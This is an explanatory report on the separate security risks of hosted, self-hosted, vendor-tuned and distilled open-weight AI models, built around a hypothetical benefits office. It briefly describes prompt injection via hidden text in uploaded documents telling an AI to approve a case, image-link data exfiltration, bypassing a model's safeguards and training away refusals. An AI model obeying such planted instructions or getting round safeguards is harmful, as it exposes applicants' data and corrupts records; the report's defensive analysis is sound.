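# Hosted services, local weights and derivative models: separate security risks and the rules that could track them

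## One model, five ways to use it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are available for anyone to download and run. Developers in the United States, China and France publish most of the leading ones, and *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) in 2025. A buyer can download such a model, use it through its developer's online service, rent it from another company that runs it in its own data centers, or buy a version that another company has retrained and renamed. Each route exposes the buyer to different people and different harms, but public debate tends not to distinguish between them. For example, the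 House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which announced an inquiry into Chinese models by two US House committee chairmen, put downloadable models and online services in one list, sorted by the company that made them.

Suppose a public benefits office in an American state has caseworkers who decide who qualifies for food aid and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. *Identifying Use Cases for AI in Medicaid Delivery*, by the government technology nonprofit Code for America, reports that such workers commonly complain of spending too much time on case documentation and too little on clients. It proposes short summaries of each file's notes as one remedy. The office therefore wants an assistant that can read a long case file and write a half-page summary. The model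 it prefers is open-weight, cheap, and made by a foreign developer.

The office is hypothetical, but states are already buying tools of this kind. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) describes a Florida budget that pays for an AI check of food-aid eligibility, and New Hampshire officials who are using Google's Gemini for unemployment claims. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. Between them, these companies used such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

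Case files are sensitive. The made-up sample records in *AI in Medicaid*, a presentation on the National Conference of State Legislatures website, include full names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. A real file would add income, household members and often illnesses. Accuracy matters as much as secrecy, because eligible people can lose their benefits over a small mismatch in reported income between two applications, as Axios notes.

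### What happens when a model answers

The model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, in which each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. During training, software runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. No programmer writes the weights, and nobody can yet read through them and list everything the model will do. After training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again or replaces the file.

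Running the finished model is called inference. A caseworker submits a prompt, here a request to summarize an attached case file. Software cuts the text into short pieces, turns the pieces into numbers and passes them through the layers, where the weights determine how each number affects the next. This calculation produces a probability for every piece of text that could follow. The software picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. In ordinary use, the computer doing the calculation therefore holds both the weights and a readable copy of the case file, and whoever controls that computer can keep the copy.

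The caseworker's request is seldom the whole prompt. The product's operator usually puts a system prompt before it, with standing instructions such as to write plainly, list missing documents and never recommend a decision. The operator can rewrite this text in a minute without changing the weights. A product also has a screen to type into, filters and perhaps a web search. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT. Offices nearly always buy a system, and two systems with identical weights can behave differently.

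An AI agent is a model connected to tools and to software that lets it work in a loop, in which it plans a step, uses a tool, takes in the result and picks the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act on connected systems. A plain summarizer gives the caseworker half a page of text, and the worst it can do directly is summarize badly. An agent with access to the case-management system might fetch pay stubs, correct an address or close a case.

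Developers and their customers have two common ways of making a new model from an old one. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. A software vendor might train the foreign model on several thousand case files paired with good summaries. The vendor ends up with a new file of weights, which are modified versions of the foreign developer's weights.

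In distillation, one model, the teacher, answers a large set of prompts, and a developer trains another model, the student, to give similar answers. The developer doesn't copy the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different design, base model and maker. Distillation can be quick. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

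### Five routes into the office

The simplest purchase is a developer-hosted service. The office opens an account with the foreign developer, and its software sends each case file to the developer's computers, which return a summary. The weights are also free to download, but this makes no difference here because the office never handles them. The office sees only the replies and has to rely on the developer to say which model produced them.

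A domestic cloud company can download the same weights and offer a third-party-hosted version. The case files then go to the cloud company, under a contract that a local court can enforce, and the foreign developer doesn't need to know about the office. The model's learned behavior stays the same, so if it omits certain facts from its summaries when the developer runs it, it will probably omit them here too, unless a filter or system prompt in the developer's service caused the omission.

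With enough hardware and staff, the office can self-host, which means running the weights on computers it controls. Bengio and colleagues point out that users who run models on their own devices keep control of sensitive data and avoid sending it to outside servers. They also note that the host of a closed model can deliver a repair to every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install one. Nobody abroad can change a self-hosting office's copy, even to fix it, so the office's own staff must notice when a flaw becomes public and decide what to do.

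The office may also use a foreign model without choosing one. It might buy a "case-file assistant" from a domestic vendor that built the product by fine-tuning the foreign weights and may not mention this in its sales material. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China gives this possibility as one reason AI models are harder to trace than foreign telecom equipment. Vendors who build on open weights also take on the flaws in those weights, though experiments are needed to determine how much of the original behavior survives fine-tuning.

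A distilled model with a different base has the most distant connection to the foreign model. Suppose a second vendor has the foreign model summarize thousands of practice files, then trains an American base model to write similar summaries. The product contains none of the foreign developer's weights, but it may reflect some of the developer's choices, because the American model learned from examples of what the foreign model included and left out. If the vendor downloaded the foreign model's weights and ran them itself, the practice files stayed with the vendor. If it used the developer's online service, it sent the files, including any information about real applicants, abroad before the product existed.

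Lineage, the record of which models and outputs went into a model, crosses borders in both directions. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint US advisory, accepts distillation as a legitimate and useful technique. But it accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a vast scale and against the terms of use. For example, it alleges that Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The foreign model that the office likes may therefore owe part of its behavior to American companies, and a label naming only one country would describe its lineage poorly.

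### Four questions for each form

Security specialists describe such dangers in a threat model. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defense of a particular thing. NIST's (2025) classification of attacks on machine learning sorts attackers by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. A buyer can use a simpler model with four parts: an asset, an adversary, the adversary's access and the harm that would follow. The claim "Foreign AI is a security risk" includes at most one of these, the adversary.

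In one threat model for the benefits office, the asset is the applicants' personal records and the adversary is a foreign government that can order the developer to hand over data. The government gets access through the case files that the office sends to the developer's servers, and the harm is exposure of the people in those files. Self-hosting, done properly, removes this threat because the files no longer reach the developer.

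Self-hosting does not protect against someone who influenced the model's training so that it treats certain applicants worse. The asset at risk is the fairness of the summaries. This adversary had access before the developer published the weights and needs none afterward.

A threat can also come from someone unconnected to the developer. An outsider might upload a document with hidden text that instructs any AI system reading it to mark a case as approved. The asset at risk is the case-management system, and the adversary gets access through the upload page. This is called agent hijacking, and an office using an American model has to plan for it too.

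In all of these, the risk depends mostly on the adversary's access, which four questions help identify: who receives the inputs, who can change the model after purchase, whose training shaped its behavior, and what the system can access. The table gives the answers for each form, assuming that both vendors run their products on servers they own or rent.

| Form | Who receives the inputs | Who can change the model after purchase | Whose training shaped its behavior | What the system can touch |
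|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted | The foreign developer | The foreign developer, at any time | The foreign developer's | The files the office sends, and any office systems it connects to the service |
| Third-party-hosted | The cloud company | The cloud company, which can swap the weights or stop offering them | The foreign developer's | The files the office sends, and any data or tools it opens to the model in that cloud |
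| Self-hosted | The office | The office | The foreign developer's | Whatever the office's network lets that server reach |
| Vendor's fine-tuned product | The vendor, and any cloud company it rents from | The vendor | The foreign developer's, then the vendor's | Whatever the product plugs into, possibly the case-management system |
| Distilled model with a different base | The vendor, and any cloud company it rents from | The vendor | The base model's developer's and the vendor's, with the foreign model's influence arriving through its outputs | Whatever the product plugs into, possibly the case-management system |

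The answers can change independently. Moving from the developer's service to the office's own server changes who receives the case files and who can change the model, but not how the model was trained. Choosing the distilled product weakens the foreign developer's influence on the model's behavior, but gives the files to a vendor that a self-hosting office would not need. What the system can access depends little on where the model came from, because the office and its suppliers decide which accounts and permissions to give it. A self-hosted agent with broad permissions could therefore do more damage to the office's records than a foreign service that only returns text.

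A domestic vendor's name on the contract is not enough to answer any of the four questions. A vendor can sell an assistant that forwards every file to the foreign developer's service and displays the reply under its own logo. In that case, the developer-hosted row applies, regardless of how the vendor markets the product.

Threat models also leave out unintended harm, which benefits offices have caused before. Michigan now uses an AI tool to read food-aid cases. Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes an earlier automated system that the state used to detect fraud. Michigan's auditor general reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraudulent and found no fraud in 93% of them. In Arkansas, an algorithm set hours of home care. Axios reports that, according to the lawyer who sued over it, the state had used the algorithm for more than a year and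 a half before anyone on staff could explain how it worked. Neither failure required an adversary, foreign or domestic. The office still has to check summaries against files, whichever row of the table it falls in.

### Attackers can download the model too

Criminals and foreign intelligence services can use open-weight models, and the benefits office may be among their targets. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues link powerful downloadable models to many incidents of misuse. Developers often train such models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and no host monitors what the model does afterward. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a case in South Korea, where an intruder breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese-made hacking tool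 that ran on a DeepSeek model.

This danger is real but separate from those in the table. The adversary runs the model on its own computer and gets in through a weakness in the victim's network. An office faces the same intruder whether it buys an American model or uses no AI. A purchasing ban would not take the model away from the adversary, because developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The office needs patched software, strong logins and working backups to defend against this threat.

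## What a foreign-hosted service collects and controls

A company that hosts its own model receives a copy of everything its customers send, and it can change or withdraw the service after they have come to rely on it. Data collection is best documented for DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States in late January 2025. Regulators in Asia and Europe have investigated the service, and security companies have examined its app and servers. The clearest example of withdrawal comes from the United States, where a government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer.

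### The path of one prompt

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office opens the DeepSeek app on an office phone, attaches a case file and asks for a summary. The app starts sending data before the caseworker types anything. NowSecure (2025), a mobile security company, recorded the app's traffic and found that on first launch it contacts outside servers to register the device, profile it and fetch settings. The caseworker also needs an account, which ties later requests to one person.

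DeepSeek (2026) states in its current privacy policy, dated February 10, 2026, that it collects the user's input, IP address, device identifiers, location data and activity logs, plus cookies on the website. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), a German regulator, found that the service processed all text entries, chat histories and uploaded files, so the input would include the whole case file.

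The file goes to DeepSeek's servers, and the company states that it collects, processes and stores personal data in China. DeepSeek keeps the input for as long as the account exists, although the model produces the summary in seconds. It also keeps data to meet legal obligations, to defend legal claims or for a business interest such as improving the service, and it sets no maximum period. The caseworker can delete the chat history in the app's settings, but the applicant, whose income and illnesses are in the file, has no account and therefore no access to that setting.

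DeepSeek also uses what it collects for training. The part of its policy for European users lists input, account data, device data, logs, location and cookies as material for training and improving its technology. The February 14, 2025 version (DeepSeek, 2025) gave the same purpose but did not list account data, location or cookies for it. The newer policy also adds training foundation models to what other companies in DeepSeek's group may do with customers' data. Training makes deletion harder, because erasing a file does not remove its influence on weights already trained on it. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and DeepSeek publishes weights that anyone can download.

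DeepSeek asks users not to submit sensitive personal data, including data about health, citizenship, immigration status or children. A Medicaid file may contain all of these, so under DeepSeek's terms a benefits office should not submit one. DeepSeek's policy also does not cover people who use its models through another company's product, and DeepSeek leaves that company to explain what happens to their data. If a domestic vendor's assistant forwards files to DeepSeek, the office would have to learn this from the vendor.

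Much of this is ordinary for a hosted service in any country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), for example, explains that the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model to study attempts to get around its safeguards. A foreign host differs mainly in which authorities can reach the data and how easily a customer can enforce the host's promises about it.

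### Investigations of DeepSeek

A privacy policy contains only what a company chooses to disclose. NowSecure ran DeepSeek's app on real Apple devices, recorded its network traffic, examined its code, and traced what it did while running. On February 6, 2025, NowSecure reported that the app sent some registration and device data without encryption, so anyone who could watch the network could read it, and an attacker in the right position could alter it. Apple's operating system normally blocks unencrypted transmissions, but DeepSeek had turned that protection off for the entire app.

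NowSecure's published examples of unencrypted data included the phone's language setting, its operating system and an identifier for the installation. The app used encrypted connections for chat messages, so the analysis did not show prompts crossing the internet in readable form. However, the app encrypted a user identifier with an outdated cipher and a key written into the app, where an attacker could extract it. It also left a username, password and encryption keys in a stored file that someone holding the unlocked phone might recover.

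Device data can make a harmless prompt more revealing. NowSecure described two hypothetical people who ask the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper, while the other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and would interest a spy. Companies can combine many such details to recognize a particular device or person, which is called fingerprinting. NowSecure acknowledged that many other apps collect data in the same way.

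Some of the data went to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States on an American telecommunications company's network. A buyer who knows the location of the first server that receives the data therefore still cannot tell where the data ends up.

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing addresses and found a database that anyone could open without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, which included users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's software. An intruder could have controlled the database and perhaps extracted passwords and files from the server, though Wiz did not try this. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not indicate whether anyone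 else had found it first.

A careless host in any country could have caused this exposure, which had nothing to do with Chinese law or a hostile government. The exposure also showed that DeepSeek was copying chats into its operating logs, which a customer might overlook when thinking only about the visible chat history.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission obtained documents from DeepSeek and announced preliminary findings on April 24, 2025. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the commission found that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or getting their permission. DeepSeek sent entire prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek argued that Volcano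 Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers helped it improve security and the app's design. The commission replied that neither purpose required the full text of prompts.

The widely reported fear that DeepSeek records how users type turned out to be less well founded than it first seemed. DeepSeek's policy had said that it collected the pattern and rhythm of users' typing, but the company told the commission that it had never done so anywhere and had added the clause while still designing the service. It then removed the clause.

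The Korean investigation led DeepSeek to change its practices within weeks. On March 17 DeepSeek began letting users opt out of training, and on April 10 it stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) notes that DeepSeek added the opt-out only after the commission pointed out that it was missing. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred. DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended new downloads and, according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*, admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean law. Downloads resumed after about two months. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek's Korean policy then named four overseas recipients and let users refuse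 the transfer.

DeepSeek also fixed several security flaws that foreign media had reported. Korea JoongAng Daily does not identify the flaws, so an office would need a new test to find out whether the current app still has the weaknesses NowSecure found.

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and did not fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The Garante rejected this argument in an order issued the following day, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), because people in Italy could still use the website. It found that DeepSeek had failed to give users proper information, explain its legal grounds for using their data, cooperate with the inquiry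 or appoint a European representative. It also treated storage in China as a breach of the duty to keep data secure, and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

On May 6, 2025, the Berlin commissioner asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores or meet the legal conditions for sending data abroad. DeepSeek did neither. On June 27 the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying DeepSeek could not show that China protected German users' data to European standards. Both companies declined to remove the app, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question*, law professor Théodore Christakis's review of the first year of enforcement.

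Christakis thinks the Berlin regulator chose the wrong legal argument. The GDPR has special rules for transfers, in which an organization passes personal data to another organization outside the EU. DeepSeek has no European branch that does this. Its Chinese company collects data directly from users, and under guidelines from the EU's data protection board, the transfer rules do not apply to direct collection. DeepSeek would still have to protect the data and have a lawful reason to use it. The distinction affects which rule a regulator can enforce, but the data goes to China in both cases.

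DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, and its December 2025 policy gave European users a right to opt out of training. Christakis points out that regulators have no obvious way to check that DeepSeek honors such requests. The company still stores Europeans' data in China and offers no European alternative. Italy's order was still in force a year after the Garante issued it.

### The power to demand data

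The Berlin commissioner's main concern was that Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data held by Chinese companies. China's National Intelligence Law, in force since 2017, requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. It also lets intelligence agencies ask them for help. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Those bodies must follow an approval procedure to collect the data.

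Lawyers disagree about how far these duties reach. The intelligence law does not define intelligence work, and it instructs agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organizations. On a narrow reading, a company must help only when another law gives the agency a specific power. Critics reply that this reading offers little protection to a company that must keep the request secret and cannot challenge it in an independent court. Lawyers also disagree about whether the duties cover foreign subsidiaries and data stored abroad, but that question matters much less for DeepSeek, which is registered in China and stores its users' data there.

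European governments worry similarly about American services. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities use legal process to demand data that a US provider controls, even if it is stored in Europe. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate remedy against US surveillance. The EU accepted a replacement in 2023, with new safeguards and a body to review complaints. It has made no such decision for China. American and Chinese law differ in how a company can challenge a demand, but a German office using an American model also has to consider what the US government could require of its supplier.

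A similar concern exists in China, where a regulator is investigating whether data from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI reached Anthropic, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

A government's legal power to demand data is not evidence that it has used that power. NowSecure showed where an app sent data, Wiz showed that DeepSeek had left chats unprotected, and the Korean commission showed that prompts reached another Chinese company. None of them showed that a Chinese agency had asked for or received a user's data.

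American officials have made stronger claims. In February 2025, Representative Josh Gottheimer said there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' sensitive data (quoted in Inside Global Tech, a legal blog). In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) alleged that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. The allegation describes a possible route to the data, but the committee's four main findings do not include a case in which the Chinese government obtained a particular user's records.

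The absence of such a case is weak reassurance, because the law requires secrecy and DeepSeek has published nothing useful about official access. Buyers can't know how often, if ever, the government demands data. That uncertainty hardly matters for public marketing copy, but the government's power to make such demands is by itself a good reason to keep thousands of files containing Social Security numbers and diagnoses off the service, since the office could not retrieve them after a demand.

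### What the host can change

The customer sees only the replies, so the host can switch to a newer or cheaper model, rewrite the system prompt or add a filter while the customer keeps sending requests to the same address.

A host can treat customers differently. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was initially given to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A less open host could make similar distinctions without announcing them. It knows each customer's account and internet address. NowSecure's list of addresses contacted by the DeepSeek app includes one whose name suggests that it looks up the country of an internet address. Websites often do this for harmless reasons, but a host could use the same information to give worse answers to one country's offices.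 An evaluator testing from a university account might never see those answers.

The host can also stop the service, either by choice or because a government orders it to. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, it received a US export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American customers.

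The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argued in a statement that day that the finding was too minor to justify withdrawing the models and that the government had given no specific details in its letter. Customers had no part in the decision and no time to prepare.

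The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, first on Anthropic's own services, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

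Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. One advantage of hosting is that Anthropic could improve security for all its customers at once. But a customer whose software had passed its tests in early June could get different results in July without having changed anything.

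Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, so an office that had already tested one of them could have switched to it. One with only a single approved model would have returned to writing summaries by hand or rushed an untested replacement into use.

### A remote model with access to the office's systems

These powers become more dangerous when the model directs an agent. Suppose the office connects a foreign-hosted model to its case-management system, and a caseworker asks the agent to check whether an applicant's income has changed. The agent's software can run on the office's own server, but it sends the request and a list of available tools to the developer's computers. The model replies with an instruction to search for recent pay stubs. The office's software runs the search and sends the results abroad, where the model selects the next step.

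The model might then request last year's application and the records of another person in the household, and each result goes to the host. With a simple summarizer, the caseworker decides which file to upload, but an agent lets a model under someone else's control choose what to fetch, limited only by the permissions the office sets.

A host's changes to the model can also do more harm when the model runs an agent that can edit records. A caseworker can compare a misleading summary with the file, but an altered model's next instruction might change the file before anyone checks. The host would not have to install software or steal a password, because the office's own software would carry out the instruction using an authorized account. The DeepSeek investigations did not find a host using customers' agents in this way. An office that grants this access is relying on every future version of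 the service, as well as the one it tested.

Sudden withdrawal of the service could also cause trouble, for example if it stopped after an agent closed an old case but before the agent opened the replacement. Agents can also make a dependency hard to see. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis of the June order, warns that companies may have to control internal tools, agents and other systems that automatically send data to a restricted model. An office needs a list of these systems before an order arrives.

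The office should enforce the agent's limits through software that it controls on its own server. That software can reject any instruction to read a file other than the one the caseworker has opened, and it can require a person to approve any change. Asking the model in the prompt to respect those limits would not be enough, because the host controls the model.

### Blocking, data limits and contracts

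The simplest control is to block the office's devices from reaching the service. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking DeepSeek on its networks on January 28, 2025, after reports that employees had used it for about two days, according to Inside Global Tech. Texas, New York and Virginia soon banned the app from state devices, and Begeek's *DeepSeek* (2026) reports that US federal civilian agencies must now remove DeepSeek. Blocking works well against casual use, but a worker can still photograph a file with a personal phone, and a vendor can receive it on a domestic server before forwarding it abroad. Blocking only servers in China would also have missed the American address that NowSecure traced to Volcengine.

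Limits on data cover some of these gaps. NASA prohibited staff from using DeepSeek with the agency's data or accessing it through agency devices and networks. A benefits office could similarly forbid staff from sharing case files with any outside service, or allow it only after they remove names, numbers and other identifying details. Removing names alone is risky, since an unusual illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone. The office can also send less, such as one page of notes instead of the full file.

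A contract can prohibit training on the office's data, set a deletion date, name every company that receives the data, and require notice before the host changes the model. It should also bind subcontractors to these duties, so that a domestic vendor cannot forward files without the office's knowledge. A contract does not cancel a host's obligations to its own government, and a state agency may struggle to enforce a judgment against a company with no assets in the country. DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea and its slower response in Europe suggest that a regulator's leverage affects how a company responds. Christakis notes that the Korean regulator had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

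Testing a model's answers for accuracy, bias or safety does not show what data the host collects or how long it keeps that data. The scores would be the same whether the host deleted the test questions immediately or kept them for ten years, because retention depends on the host's servers and policies. NowSecure and Wiz found the problems they reported by examining the app's traffic and the company's infrastructure. NowSecure urged organizations to ban the app, but suggested that they could still use DeepSeek's model by running it themselves or through another host such as Microsoft.

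## What changes when the weights run on another computer

Downloaded weights cannot send data to their developer, because they are only numbers and cannot open a network connection. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, points out that Western measures against Chinese models have targeted hosted services, whereas open models on a user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere". This is true of the weights, but an office always runs them with software. Data can leave only through that software, through a tool connected to it, or in the text it produces.

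In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models, used an open-weight model on its own infrastructure to investigate a break-in by an intruder's AI agents. Its staff had first tried hosted models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, full of attack commands and references to stolen credentials, but the hosts' safeguards blocked the material. They then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside Hugging Face's environment.

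### How data can still get out

An inference server is the program that loads the weights, accepts requests and returns replies. Some of these programs send usage data to their developers. By default, vLLM, a common choice, sends its engineers the type of model in use, the cloud provider, and details of the processor, memory and graphics cards, according to its *Usage Stats Collection*. The published example of a report contains no prompts, and an administrator can turn the reports off. The reports go to vLLM's maintainers regardless of who trained the model. If an office had promised applicants that nothing leaves the server, running vLLM with its default settings would break that promise.

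Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, poses a bigger risk. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* states that the company has no access to prompts that users process locally, although it may collect details such as the app's version and the number of requests. But since September 2025 it has also offered models that run on Ollama's servers, and one of the first was a large DeepSeek model. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) shows that these appear in the same list as downloaded models and answer through the same local address. A technician could test the office's assistant with a small local model, switch to a larger one by changing only its name, and unknowingly send every later case file over the internet.

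When a model runs in Ollama's cloud, its name ends in "cloud", the list shows no file size, and the user has to sign in, but these signs are easy to miss. Ollama says it does not keep the data. Ollama's *Cloud* mentions a setting that disables cloud features, which a self-hosting office should use.

Data can also leave the office through an agent's tools, for example in the terms of a web search or the text of an email. A developer who had trained a model to leak data would depend on such a tool, or on the text the model writes for people to read.

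A model's summary can leak data if the caseworker's browser automatically loads images from web addresses in the text. Suppose the summary includes an image address that contains the applicant's Social Security number. The browser will request that address without a click, and whoever runs the website can find the number in its logs. The model might produce such an address because of its training, but an instruction hidden in an uploaded document is a more likely cause. Showing summaries as plain text, without images or live links, prevents this leak.

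### Renting the weights from another company

An office that moves from the developer's service to a domestic cloud sends its case files to the cloud host instead of the developer. How much the office gains depends largely on the host's terms.

Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older "classic" version of its Foundry platform, describes two arrangements. In the first, Microsoft puts the weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. In the second, Microsoft runs the model and the customer pays by the amount of text. In this second arrangement, Microsoft is a data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. It does not share prompts or replies with the model's developer or use them to train any model, and it processes them within the geography the customer chose. Microsoft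 adds in a separate post on securing such models that its platform has no connection to the developers while the models run.

The developer can still learn who uses its model, because Microsoft may give the model's publisher a customer's contact details and volume of use. A Chinese developer might find out that a state benefits office relies on its model, and how heavily, without seeing a case file. That hardly matters for food aid, but an intelligence agency would object to revealing the same information about itself.

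Renting from a domestic host also exposes data to domestic legal demands. Ferrari describes a copyright lawsuit that news organizations brought against OpenAI. In January 2026, a federal judge in New York ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT users' chats, with identifying details removed. The company was able to obey because it had kept the chats on its servers. A benefits office should ask any host, domestic or foreign, how long it keeps prompts.

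Hosts can also change their terms. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* described a setting that let Amazon share prompts and replies with the models' developers. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for renting models, had to accept this setting before they could use certain models. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had broken the promise that brought regulated companies to Bedrock. The current version states that Bedrock does not share customers' content with developers and that customers can choose to have nothing stored, though some models are then unavailable.

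Amazon now does the required reviews itself and keeps the content for up to 30 days, but currently only for three versions of Claude Fable. Anthropic keeps these models' weights closed and can set conditions on access. DeepSeek would have much less leverage over a cloud company because, as Christakis notes, it released its models under an open-source license that lets organizations run them on their own infrastructure.

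Some services pass customers' prompts to other companies, called hosts, that run the models. OpenRouter, for example, gives customers one account for many models on many hosts. The customer names a model, and OpenRouter picks a host to run it. OpenRouter states that each host has its own rules on storing prompts and training on them. Customers can exclude hosts that train on prompts, and another setting favors hosts that don't routinely store them. Without such settings, OpenRouter does not choose hosts by how long they keep data.

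OpenRouter promises to process a prompt entirely within the United States or the European Union only on its Business and Enterprise plans, and only for requests that the customer sends to a separate regional address. An office that summarizes files through an ordinary account could request an open-weight model by name and have one file go to a domestic host and the next to a host abroad, possibly the model's foreign developer. The summaries would look the same. OpenRouter also stores details such as the length of each request. It sorts a small sample of prompts into categories and says it does so anonymously.

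Ordinary business software can also reroute data. UiPath, which sells tools for automating office work, temporarily sends data to another region when the customer's own region has no copy of the model available. UiPath uses American models, but a vendor could handle a foreign one the same way. The office's contract should name every company that receives data, list the permitted countries, and require that a request fail when no permitted host is available. The failure will alert caseworkers, who otherwise couldn't tell that a request had been rerouted.

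A buyer should also check that the host runs the weights properly. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based graphics processors. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science test to rule out errors in its setup, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The benefits office could run a similar check by comparing a host's summaries of a few dozen practice files with those from a copy it trusts.

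### Code that arrives with the numbers

A model download is a folder that contains the weights, usually with a configuration file and a template for arranging prompts, and sometimes with programs. Some weights files also contain programs. These programs can open a network connection, although the weights themselves cannot.

Malicious code in model files usually relies on pickle, a Python format for saving data. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a pickle file includes a small program for rebuilding the saved data, which runs when someone loads the file. Rapid7, another security company, found pickle files on Hugging Face that downloaded a backdoor program and ran it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns users about such attacks, and the site lists the outside code that each pickle file calls on. PyTorch, a leading toolkit for building models,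 now loads only the weights from these files by default.

Files in Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, contain no program to run. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a simple header followed by raw numbers. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. Staff can convert old files to the new format, but they should do it on an isolated machine, since converting a file means opening it. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion tool that could run an attacker's code during conversion.

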